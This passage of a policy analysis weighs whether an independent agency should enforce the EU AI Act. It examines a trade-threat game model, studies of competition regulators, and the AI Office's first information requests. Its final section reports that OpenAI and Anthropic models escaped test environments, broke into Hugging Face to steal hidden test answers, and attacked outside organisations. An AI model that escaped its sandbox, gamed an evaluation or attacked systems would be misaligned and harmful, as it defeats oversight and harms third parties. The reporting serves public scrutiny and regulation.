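The punctual start does not prove that the Commission puts safety first, either. A Commission that cared only about European competitiveness might well have delayed the rules on high-risk systems, which affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, and kept the rules on models with systemic risk, which apply mostly to American companies. Even Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, the best-known European developer of such models, has argued that Europe's key problem is a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

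The Commission can spare a frontier developer without changing the law, by leaving the safety duties in place and declining to open a case. To postpone the high-risk rules, it had to publish a proposal, defend it for eight months and win votes in Parliament and the Council.

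## September 2025 to March 2026: the economic case for an independent enforcer

In September 2025, the economist Mario Mariniello argued in Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. He based his argument on the point that a foreign government gains from asking for a case to be dropped only if the Commission is free to drop it. He proposed that an independent authority take over the Commission's enforcement of the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act. In March 2026, he added a formal model in Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, though by then he recommended the change only for the DSA.

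In the 1990s, critics who thought the Commission decided competition cases too politically had already proposed an independent European Cartel Office (Guidi 2015, *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*). Only Germany backed it. The EU later relieved the overburdened Commission by sharing the work with national competition authorities.

### Why he expects errors in both directions

A political Commission with goals in climate, technology, trade and defence has a lot to lose in a trade dispute. Mariniello therefore expects it to under-enforce, meaning to apply rules less strictly than their text and the facts warrant. He gives three examples of the Commission yielding to trade threats. In 2012 it gave up extending the EU's emissions trading system to flights from outside the EU. In July 2021 it suspended work on a digital levy under American pressure. In 2024 it removed sovereignty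 requirements from a planned certificate for cloud services, after the United States threatened to shut European companies out of its public procurement.

These examples show that trade threats can sway the Commission, but all three concerned the content of the rules, not whether a particular company had broken them. An independent enforcer would have had no say in them, and the US government could still press the Commission to propose a weaker law.

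Mariniello also expects over-enforcement, where the Commission treats a foreign company more harshly than the facts warrant because European firms would benefit. The DMA aims at "fairness" and the AI Act at reducing "systemic risks", and these terms are loose enough to let the Commission act on other motives. He thinks the strategy is mistaken even judged by its own aims, because protection from rivals weakens the incentive to innovate and unpredictable rules deter investors. He also fears that the Commission would assign its staff to cases against big American companies and neglect mergers and subsidies within Europe.

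As evidence of protectionist pressure, he counts how often the phrase "protect European" appears in Commission documents on digital and related policies. It appeared about four times a year from 2000 to 2019, and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. However, the count could also include sentences about protecting European consumers or children.

The two errors do not cancel each other out, since leniency towards offenders and undeserved fines both weaken a developer's reason to comply.

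### The enforcement game

Bruegel models the American threat as a two-player game in which the EU decides whether to enforce its digital rules against an American company and the United States decides whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement benefits the EU by *B* and harms the United States by *L*. A trade war harms the EU by *D*<sub>EU</sub> and the United States by *D*<sub>US</sub>. Mariniello assumes that *B* is larger than *L*, so enforcement does more good than harm overall, but smaller than *D*<sub>EU</sub>, so enforcement is not worth a trade war to the EU.

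Suppose *B* is 3, *L* is 2, *D*<sub>EU</sub> is 5 and *D*<sub>US</sub> is 4. Each cell gives the EU's result first and the US's second.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | −2, −6 | 3, −2 |
| EU does not enforce | −5, −4 | 0, 0 |

In normal circumstances the EU enforces and the United States accepts it, which gives the EU a payoff of 3 and the United States −2. Enforcing is better for the EU whether the United States imposes a tariff (−2 rather than −5) or not (3 rather than 0). A tariff makes the United States worse off whether the EU enforces (−6 rather than −2) or not (−4 rather than 0). Neither could therefore do better by changing course alone.

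Now suppose the United States convinces everyone that it will answer enforcement with a tariff, even if the tariff also hurts the United States. The EU can no longer get 3. Enforcing would now bring a tariff and leave the EU at −2, so it chooses leniency, which brings no tariff and leaves it at 0. The threat leaves the United States 2 points better off, and it never has to impose the tariff.

Finally, suppose that an independent agency decides the cases and the Commission cannot stop it, which removes the bottom row of the table. The United States now gets −6 with a tariff and −2 without one, so it has no reason to carry out the threat, and the EU gets its 3 back. Game theorists call this "burning the bridge", after an army that destroys its own line of retreat and so gives the enemy no reason to try to frighten it into retreating.

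### How likely retaliation must be for the agency to help

The last result depends on how the United States reacts to the agency. Let *r* be the chance that it imposes a tariff after the EU has enforced. The EU can then expect

3 × (1 − *r*) − 2 × *r* = 3 − 5*r*,

which is better than the 0 it gets from leniency only if *r* is below 60%. In general, *r* must be below *B* / *D*<sub>EU</sub>.

In this model, enforcement benefits the EU only if the risk of retaliation is below 60%, whoever enforces. A Commission that estimated the risk at 40% would enforce without any reform. If the risk stayed at 80% after the reform, the agency would enforce anyway and the EU could expect to lose 1 point, so the EU would have done better with a Commission that gave in. An agency therefore helps only if its existence lowers the risk from above 60% to below it.

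Mariniello expects it would, because the United States would get nothing in return for its tariffs. But he also describes the second Trump administration as willing to hurt itself, citing its 2025 tariffs on cars from Canada and Mexico, which damaged American manufacturers. Such a government might punish the EU anyway, if only to warn other countries. He answers that retaliation would become harder to sustain over time, which is plausible but goes beyond a single-round game. The US Supreme Court limited the president's tariff powers in February 2026, although he can still retaliate against foreign measures he considers discriminatory.

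Britain offers a partial test of whether a regulator's independence protects enforcement from US pressure. In January 2026 its independent regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom with retaliation. Ofcom's independence did not prevent the threat. Bruegel calls the threat empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations or fines, but that is a prediction about what the United States would do next.

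The model has other simplifications. In the model, enforcement always benefits the EU, so there are no mistaken or protectionist cases, and the model can't support the half of Mariniello's argument about over-enforcement. The modelled agency cares only about enforcing the rules properly, and nobody can undo the delegation. In practice, the Commission could propose to change the law or cut the agency's budget. The model also treats the EU as a single player, although a country that exports many cars to America would lose more from a tariff than one that exports few.

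### When the temptation comes from the Commission's own plans

The game is about foreign threats, but much of the objection to the Commission's two roles is about its industrial policy. There the Commission faces no opponent who would withdraw a threat because an agency had taken over the case, so the reasoning about burnt bridges does not apply.

An argument from monetary policy fits better. A government promises low inflation, but before an election it is tempted to boost employment with low interest rates. Employers and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so inflation rises but employment does not. An independent central bank makes the promise believable. The Commission could likewise promise strict supervision of AI models and then be tempted to spare a developer it has supported. If developers expect that, they will spend less on safety from the start.

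Suppose fining such a developer would improve safety by 3 points but set back the Commission's industrial plans by 4. The Commission would spare the company, while an agency responsible only for safety would fine it. Whether the fine leaves Europe better off depends on what the 4 points represent. If they are mostly embarrassment for the officials who chose the project, Europe gains 3. If they are lost jobs and computing capacity, Europe loses 1 in this case, and the agency is worth having only if its firmness persuades later developers to comply.

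Independence could also prevent some unjustified fines. Suppose that fining a foreign developer without good grounds does 1 point of harm but gives its European rivals 2 points of benefit. The Commission might be tempted to impose that fine, while an independent agency would not. However, an agency that answers only for safety may be too strict, because it is blamed for accidents but not for products that never reach the market.

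The argument therefore applies only in part. A smaller reform might be enough to guard against the Commission's own industrial ambitions. The people who decide cases would no longer be responsible for the success of the gigafactories.

### What research on competition authorities found

Mariniello conceded in March 2026 that there was "as yet no evidence" of the Commission enforcing any of the three laws incorrectly. The Commission could not yet enforce the duties on AI models. Under the other two laws it had found only three infringements, by Apple, Meta and X, and no court had reviewed those decisions. Cases that the Commission never opened are even harder to judge, but he mentions one anecdote. In August 2025 X sent the Commission an assessment of the risks on its platform that did not mention people using its AI model Grok to make sexualised images of minors. Such images spread on X the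 following January.

His case therefore rests on the risk of distorted enforcement, for which he relies on research about other regulators. The study most favourable to his case, Koop and Hanretty's *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (2018), compared competition authorities in 30 mostly rich democracies from 2005 to 2014. It counted an authority as a new one after each reform, giving 46 authorities and 315 yearly observations. It scored formal independence from features of the founding law, such as the length of the head's term and the grounds for dismissal. It measured quality by the star rating that the trade publication Global Competition Review gives each authority, based on a survey of lawyers, economists and other users and on its editors' judgement.

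Authorities with more independence had better ratings, even after Koop and Hanretty allowed for staff numbers, legal powers and the overall effectiveness of the country's government. An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of at least four stars out of five. Moving it into the top fifth for independence raised that chance to just over 40%, a bigger improvement than 100 extra staff would bring. Requiring authorities to send politicians plans, budgets and reports did not improve their ratings and may have lowered them, so adding such duties to make a powerful agency acceptable may weaken its performance.

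The study does not test the reform that Mariniello proposes. Koop and Hanretty left out authorities that were part of a ministry, so they compared more independent agencies with less independent ones and did not compare agencies with political bodies. The ratings also reward vigorous enforcement and victories in court, so they are poorly suited to detecting over-enforcement. Some authorities were also exceptions to the study's finding. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lower independence scores and rose from four stars to five, while the Mexican and Turkish authorities scored high on independence and finished with three.

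Guidi tested whether a more independent competition authority attracted foreign investment or kept consumer prices down, using 432 yearly observations from 27 EU countries between 1993 and 2009. He found no significant effect on either. But this test could miss a real effect, because consumer prices result from billions of transactions, few of which involve a cartel, and none of his economic and political variables did much to explain foreign investment either. In an earlier paper, *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?*, Guidi had found that more independent authorities investigated more cases. He later warned against relying on such counts, because authorities define an investigation differently and one decision against a multinational can matter more than 20 small ones.

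The results may be mixed because formal independence matters less than independence in practice, as Guidi (2015) suggests in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*. Ma (2010), in *Competition authority independence, antitrust effectiveness, and institutions*, found that actual independence went with more effective enforcement and formal independence did not. Guidi also found that formal independence had no effect, but he did not measure actual independence. He therefore confirms only Ma's finding about formal independence, although Bruegel cites him as confirming Ma's result as a whole.

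*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) finds that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. This complicates both sides' arguments, because the AI Office could act independently inside the Commission if its superiors let it, and a new agency could defer to politicians if they chose a compliant head. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) describes a long chain from the statute to actual independence, then to decisions and finally to results, and any link can fail.

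None of these correlations proves that independence caused the better work. Governments that care about competition may give their authority more independence and also better staff, more political support and clearer laws. Researchers can control for some of these factors, but they cannot assign independence at random.

### Banks that lobby

Bruegel's argument also depends on evidence that pressure changes enforcement, and its most striking number comes from American banking. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2018) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. If they acted against ten out of 100 banks that did not lobby, they would act against five or six out of 100 similar banks that did. A 2015 working paper version covers 1999 to 2012 and includes 360 lobbying banks, a small minority of all banks, and 2,422 severe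 actions, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice.

Banks choose whether to lobby, which makes the comparison difficult. A large bank may lobby more and also be harder to punish, without one causing the other. Lambert therefore looked for factors that make lobbying easier without directly affecting a regulator's decision. In the working paper, he used the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington and the number of offices it had at the start. Distance is a reasonable choice, but the number of offices is more doubtful because it reflects the bank's size.

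If lobbying does reduce enforcement, regulators may be doing favours for the banks that lobby, or the banks may be harmlessly giving regulators information that shows they are safe. Lambert thinks favours are more likely, because the lobbying banks were in worse shape. In his Cato Institute summary, *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, he reports that their risk of default was 12% higher and their return on assets almost 50% lower. He accepts that information may play some part.

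In *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2023) studied 173 large US bank holding companies and their subsidiaries. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions against the banks of well-governed groups and more against those of badly governed groups. If regulators were simply returning favours, bad governance should not have reversed the effect. In their model, a regulator acting in the public interest uses what it learns from lobbying to concentrate on the cases where an investigation does most good.

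Lambert's result also supports an independent agency less than Bruegel implies. He studied the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and the effect appeared at all three, although the first two are independent agencies by American standards. Their independence from politicians evidently did not protect them from the banks' influence. The effect was strongest at the Comptroller's office, which is part of the Treasury, and that partly fits Mariniello's view.

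An AI agency would face the same danger. It would supervise a few rich companies that know far more about their models than it does and could offer its engineers better-paid jobs. Koop and Hanretty warn that regulators of a single sector are much more exposed to such influence than competition authorities, which deal with the whole economy.

### Enforcement of the DMA before and after Trump's return

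Küsters's *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, published in June 2026, compared the Commission's enforcement of the DMA before and after 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It used a university database of official documents. Six of the seven companies that the DMA regulates most closely are American. The counts of decisions and press releases below are calculated from the paper's monthly rates.

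| | March 2024 to January 2025 (10.5 months) | January 2025 to May 2026 (16.5 months) | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 36 | 67 | +18% |
| Formal enforcement decisions | about 14 | about 14 | −37% |
| Press releases | about 12 | about 27 | +42% |

The Commission published more but decided less often, as one would expect if it was avoiding confrontation with Washington. But each period had only 14 decisions, and if the Commission had decided cases at a steady rate throughout, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The earlier period also begins in the month when the main duties took effect and the Commission opened five investigations at once, so a slower pace afterwards is unsurprising.

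Küsters also reports that records of workshops, where outsiders can comment on a company's compliance, fell from 12 to four. The two totals cover periods of different length, so the change in the monthly rate depends on when the first 12 workshops took place. The rate fell by almost four fifths if they all took place after March 2024, but did not change if they go back to the start of the database in December 2020.

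He acknowledges that the figures are consistent with political interference but do not prove it, and that the DMA's natural development or a shortage of staff could also explain them. The Commission's only two DMA fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, came three months after Trump took office. A Commission that had simply given in to political pressure would not have imposed them, although pressure might have made them smaller.

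A single well-documented case would be stronger evidence than these counts. Küsters describes a possible one. By mid-May 2026 the Commission had prepared a substantial fine against Google over its search engine but had not issued it, and press reports said that the College of Commissioners had intervened after American pressure. He thinks that if documents confirmed this, someone could challenge the Commission in court for misuse of powers, which means using a legal power for a purpose other than its intended one.

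Küsters expects the same problem with AI models, because the AI Office is also part of the Commission. A court challenge would probably be harder under the AI rules, because the DMA requires the Commission to "take the necessary actions" to monitor compliance, whereas the procedural rules for AI models allow it to open proceedings but do not require it to.

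## 2026: the case for keeping enforcement in the Commission

The most careful case for leaving AI enforcement with the Commission comes from Mariniello himself. In September 2025 he wrote for Bruegel that the seriousness of political pressure outweighed any drawback of moving digital enforcement to an independent body. He already knew that the main drawback was a separate agency's weaker influence on new laws, which may make those laws worse. In a March 2026 Bruegel piece, he concluded that this drawback was reason enough to keep enforcement of the AI Act in the Commission, at least for now, though he still wanted an agency for the DSA.

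### Rules that are still changing

Mariniello would keep enforcement of the AI Act in the Commission for now because lawmakers keep rewriting the Act. They added the rules on general-purpose models in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Commission proposed amendments before the whole Act applied. AI Office staff help draft such proposals, and he expects the drafting to suffer badly if the Commission loses those staff. He sees less of a problem with moving enforcement of the DSA out of the Commission. The DSA's text is broad enough for the Commission to fill in through guidelines, and it attracts the most political pressure because it affects free speech. He accepts that an agency for AI may become desirable once the rules settle.

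The small size of the AI Office strengthens his argument. Its AI Safety unit has just over 40 people. If they all moved to an agency, the Commission would draft rules for frontier models with few staff who had examined one. If half moved, both bodies would be short of experts.

In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026), Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, an independent analyst, reply that the rules will have settled in time for a new agency. They want a Digital Enforcement Agency under the next EU budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. They argue that by then companies will have had two years under the provisions that matter.

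The dates support them only in part. By January 2028, the duties on model developers will have applied for 29 months, but the Commission will have had the power to enforce them for only 17. The rules for high-risk uses will have applied for one month. The Commission also plans a "fitness check" of its digital laws for early 2027, which could lead to further amendments.

However, much of the instability Mariniello describes lies outside the rules on AI models. The Digital Omnibus on AI mainly delayed the high-risk rules, which national authorities enforce, and did not change the timetable for model developers. Waiting for AI law to settle could also mean waiting indefinitely, because the technology keeps changing. It may be enough for the agency's experts to advise the Commission's drafters from outside. Zenner and Koomen propose that the agency publish yearly assessments of emerging risks,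 although this would give experts less influence than helping to write the law.

Setting up an agency also takes time. Mariniello expects a DSA enforcement agency to take three to four years, judging by AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. An AI agency that lawmakers approved in 2028 might not be fully working until 2031 or 2032, and until then the Commission would have to enforce the Act with staff who knew their jobs were moving. Greens/EFA's *Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws in the EU* (2022), a study for the Green group in Parliament, found that giving DSA and DMA enforcement to the Commission might be justified in the short term, because a new institution would take time to set up. But the same argument could be made every year, and if the EU had started in 2022, it could have a working agency now.

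### Related cases under one roof

One AI product can fall under several EU laws. An assistant built into a search engine may raise questions about its underlying model under the AI Act, about harmful content under the DSA, and about favouring its owner's other services under the DMA. The Commission can examine all three, as well as questions of competition law. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first review of the DMA, lists proceedings on how Google must open Android to other AI services, and a competition case over Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp.

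If an agency took over only the AI Act, two bodies might question the same engineers about the same product and then order incompatible changes. Similarly, Mariniello argues that separating DMA enforcement from competition enforcement would make companies more likely to be charged twice for the same infringement, which EU law forbids.

Zenner and Koomen answer that working in the same institution has not made the Commission's teams act coherently. They report that the AI Office and the teams for the DSA and the DMA have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes, which concern all of them. By their count, the Commission has enforcement powers under only 12 of the EU's 171 digital laws, so much of the coordination has to happen between institutions anyway. *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), also finds that the existing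 framework does not always ensure good coordination between regulators.

The case for keeping enforcement together in the Commission is strong against an agency that handles only AI, but much weaker against one that takes over all three laws, since that agency would lose only the link with competition law. The case also does not justify having AI supervisors share a director with the people who promote AI.

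### The record in competition law

The Commission has enforced competition law for decades while pursuing industrial and trade policy, and has repeatedly won against very large companies. In September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google and an order for Apple to repay €13 billion in state aid. A year later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, according to Dawn's *EU hits Google with 2.95bn euro fine despite Trump threats*. Google has also lost its appeal against a $4.5 billion fine, according to McNeil's *EU hits Google with $1 billion fine over its Play app store* (2026). These results are hard to reconcile with claims that the Commission always gives in to the US government or invents cases to help European firms.

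These victories are good evidence against over-enforcement, but outsiders can learn little from them about cases that the Commission dropped. Dawn reported that Ribera, the competition commissioner, had paused the advertising fine, seemingly for fear of American retaliation. In *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026), Bertuzzi recalls media reports that trade commissioner Šefčovič had lobbied to delay a sanction against Google, apparently the same one. The Commission imposed the fine within days of the news that it was on hold.

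Something similar seems to have happened with the DMA fine over Google's search engine that Küsters described as prepared but not issued. In *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (April 2026), the digital rights network EDRi referred to reports that von der Leyen had delayed the fine. EDRi treated the reports as unconfirmed, whereas Zenner and Koomen state as fact that she ordered the delay.

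On 23 July the Commission fined Google €460 million over search and €430 million over its app store, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The US trade representative had warned the EU to stop penalising American technology companies, and the White House was expected to impose new tariffs the next day, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

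If the reports are right, political pressure delayed both penalties but stopped neither. Critics had feared worse when the search fine had not appeared, though outsiders cannot tell whether the delay changed the amount. Delay could also do more harm in an AI case, because a dangerous flaw left in a model for a few more months could kill people, whereas biased search rankings cost competitors money.

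The competition record is also an imperfect guide to the AI Office. A specialist department prepares competition cases, and decades of court judgments limit how it can decide them. The AI Office belongs to a department that also funds the AI industry, and there is not yet a comparable body of case law on AI models.

### The Commission's answer on trade pressure

The Commission has replied to the charge of political interference, though mostly about the DMA and the DSA. EDRi had complained about reports that DMA enforcement was part of the trade talks, and two directors answered on behalf of Ribera and Virkkunen. In the European Commission's *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement* (2025), they wrote that European digital rules and decisions "are not linked to trade negotiations", and cited completed and ongoing cases as evidence of neutral enforcement. They sent the letter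 on 6 August 2025, about a month before the reported pause in the Google advertising case.

A spokesperson said in June 2025 that the EU would not adjust how it applies its laws to suit others, according to Agence Europe's *Under pressure from US, European Commission continues to deny any relaxation*. But around the same time, Ribera told a German newspaper that she favoured dialogue with companies and "the political forces involved" if regulation caused problems. She has since described upholding the digital rules as a constitutional obligation, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaffirms commitment to Digital Markets Act enforcement*.

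Comparable statements about the AI Act or the proposal for an independent agency are hard to find. The Commission defended central enforcement in its DMA review, but compared it with a patchwork of national rules rather than with an EU agency. Mariniello points out that some respondents to the consultation for that review had called for the DMA to be insulated from wider political considerations.

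In 2022 Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, came close to conceding the critics' point. He explained that EU law requires an independent authority to enforce data protection. "Therefore, the Commission could not have enforcing powers" in that field, he said, like those it has under the DMA and the DSA. He may only have been describing a legal category, but his remark implies that the Commission does not count as independent by the standard the EU applies to data protection.

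### Who should make political judgements

Some decisions about AI models are partly political. Suppose a developer has reduced the chance that its model will help someone build a biological weapon, but further safeguards would make the model much less useful to medical researchers. Engineers can estimate both effects, but those estimates don't determine how much risk Europeans should accept. A defender of the present arrangement can argue that people whom Parliament can remove should make that decision.

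Parliament does watch enforcement. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen disclosed the AI Office's staff numbers in answer to a Polish member who had asked, following revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. *Two years of DMA* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that Parliament also called for faster and stronger enforcement of the DMA in 2026. The centre-left group reportedly asked for a formal inquiry into whether the Commission was failing to enforce the DSA.

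These checks work poorly when nobody outside the Commission knows that a case exists. Members of Parliament are unlikely to vote out the whole College over one shelved investigation. Parliament can also exert political pressure itself, because a majority could urge the Commission to be lenient with a European developer. Court review favours neither side, since companies could challenge an agency's decisions in the same courts.

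*Limited Politicisation*, an academic article based on EU competition law, defends political influence on the grounds that listening to society's concerns helps a regulator resist attacks, and that shutting them out invites a backlash. For example, before accepting a company's promise to change its conduct, the Commission asks competitors and customers to comment. The article cites research suggesting that regulators with less delegated power may face fewer challenges to their authority, because objectors can be heard before a decision.

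But the article is about openness to many interests, which it distinguishes from politicians taking back control of decisions. It supports letting hospitals, software companies and safety researchers comment on a proposed remedy, but not postponing a fine because a trade commissioner wants it. An independent agency could hold the same consultations.

### Political weight against very large companies

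The US government may retaliate if the EU fines the developer of a leading American model or bans the model. President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose sanctions on EU officials who enforce the DSA, and in December the United States imposed visa restrictions on former commissioner Thierry Breton. The head of a new agency would face such threats without a Commissioner's political standing or any say over trade policy. The Commission negotiates for the whole Union and can threaten countermeasures.

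The same political weight gives others a reason to threaten the Commission, as Mariniello's enforcement game shows. In November 2025 Ribera accused the United States of blackmailing the Commission through trade talks, and French President Emmanuel Macron accused the Commission of being afraid to take on large American technology companies. If enforcement moved to an agency, the Commission would keep its trade powers and could still use them to defend the agency's staff. It is less certain that the Commission would do so for a decision it had not made and might dislike.

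The Greens/EFA study also argues that the largest platforms have so much money that a single well-resourced regulator has a better chance of making them comply than many small regulators that might disagree. This is a good reason to enforce at EU level, but a large EU agency would meet the same need.

### How an agency could fail

An independent agency could have little influence. Mariniello warns that the Commission might sideline it when drafting laws, and that new legislation can affect markets more than any case the agency brings. Parliament and the Council could require the Commission to consult the agency, but they could not make the Commission follow its advice.

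Companies could also capture an agency, or governments could put a pliable person in charge. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is a discouraging example. EU law requires it to be independent, but Zenner and Koomen cite a finding by the campaign group noyb that the Irish regulator closed 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. They also note that Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner in 2025. noyb brings many of these complaints itself, so it is not neutral. An EU agency would, however, depend less than an Irish one on a single country that hosts the companies.

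The Commission faces similar dangers. Spending on digital lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, and the five largest American platforms had more than one meeting a day with the Commission. Zenner and Koomen also list disputes over senior EU appointments, including an alleged attempt by the Commission to install one of its own people as European Data Protection Supervisor. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design an agency carefully, but it would justify keeping enforcement in the Commission only if the Commission were harder to capture than an agency, which nobody has shown.

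### Trust as a reason for strict enforcement

Defenders of the current arrangement can also argue that firm rules help the industry because customers buy AI they trust. If that is right, a commissioner who wants more AI in Europe, such as Virkkunen, has her own reason to enforce the Act strictly.

This may well be true of the industry as a whole over many years. In a particular case, though, the benefits of strict enforcement are spread across every developer and customer, while the immediate burden falls on one company. That company may have a gigafactory contract or government backing. The Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk rules partly for competitiveness, so it evidently does not think every safeguard helps growth.

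At her confirmation hearing in November 2024, Virkkunen promised drastic cuts in bureaucracy and more investment in research, but struggled to reassure members of Parliament that she could stand up to large American platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment*. If growth depends on trust, customers need to believe that the supervisor is impartial, which might be easier if it had no stake in the industry's success.

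### Separating the roles inside the Commission

Some reformers want to divide the Commission's roles without handing enforcement to a separate agency straight away. In *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness*, a paper for CERRE, De Streel and Meyers (2025) find several conflicts among those roles. The Commission may hesitate to take a government to court when it needs that government's vote for a new law. It also assesses its own laws, and De Streel and Meyers think it played down the harm that data protection rules did to innovation in smaller technology firms. Foreign governments will try to negotiate over enforcement if they think it is political.

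CERRE's members include regulators and the companies they regulate. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the paper, although CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents. All three would benefit from predictable enforcement, but they might also benefit from a long reorganisation that took up their regulator's time.

De Streel and Meyers's more modest option is to set up independent teams within the Commission for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. The AI Office could then have a head of enforcement with no responsibility for innovation programmes. But the College would still make the final decision, as the Atomic Energy Commission's leaders did after moving its regulatory staff to separate premises. The reported delay of the Google search fine illustrates the limits of such a reform, because the competition department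 was separate from the trade department and, according to Zenner and Koomen, had already prepared the fine.

The more ambitious option would divide the Commission into a geopolitical executive, a regulatory authority and an internal market agency. De Streel and Meyers say in their summary that the agency would manage competition and industrial policy, but in the main text that it would make sure member countries follow single market rules. In the summary's version, one body would both support European companies and police competition between them. AI supervision would presumably go to the regulatory authority in either version. De Streel and Meyers warn that reorganisation could take a long time and might permanently remove some of the benefits of working together.

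Zenner and Koomen summarise a lighter reform that Ryan and colleagues suggested in 2024. Senior officials from the relevant departments would form a Digital Enforcement and Resilience Taskforce, using existing powers and no new law. The taskforce could help the AI Office and the DSA team agree on how to handle deepfakes, but it would have no power to decide cases.

The table applies these options to the ways in which the Commission's roles could interfere with enforcement.

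| Reform | Stake in the industry's success | Conflicting goals under one leadership | Enforcement as a bargaining chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Smaller for the officials on a case, unchanged for the College | Eased if the enforcement team controls its own staff and budget | Remains, because the College decides |
| Three-way division | Largely removed | Largely removed | Removed only if the regulatory authority has the final say |
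| Internal taskforce | Unchanged | Slightly eased if senior officials pay more attention to enforcement | Unchanged |

The taskforce could start soonest, and separate teams would also keep the AI Office's experts close to the people who draft the law. CERRE's *DMA Regulatory Interplays* (2026) recommends closer cooperation between regulators in the medium term and considering an independent enforcement agency later. A regulatory authority with the final say on cases would in effect be such an agency, and Mariniello's worry about losing drafting expertise would apply to it too.

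## August to December 2026: the first months of enforcement

The Commission announced on 30 July 2026 that its AI Office would start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. The gigafactory tender opened the same day. Officials presented the enforcement team to the press on 31 July, and *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) described the team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. That week, news outlets were reporting that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. Officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

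Between then and early December, the Commission sent formal requests for information to several developers. It did not announce any model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines under its new powers.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he had a close view of how the AI Office dealt with them. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts is too late. The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del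 AI Act* (2026).

The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training material or had not answered earlier informal questions. The Office sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

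Virkkunen did not name the recipients. According to a guest on Jahangir's podcast, the news service MLex identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as three of them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. That is a sensible way to save work, but one would also expect a supervisor with conflicting goals to hold long informal talks instead of taking formal steps. A full list of recipients would help. If it showed that Mistral had received the same questions as its American rivals, that would count against the suspicion that the Commission favours European developers.

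The Office chose its mildest tool, sending letters headed "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them less simple than the heading suggested. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for ignoring it.

The AI Office also filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. These channels could make it harder for the Commission to drop a case unnoticed, because someone outside it would know about the complaint.

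### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were trying to steal the test's hidden answers, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the four dangers that the Code of Practice requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess in every case.

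Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. It then sent formal requests, which became public in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

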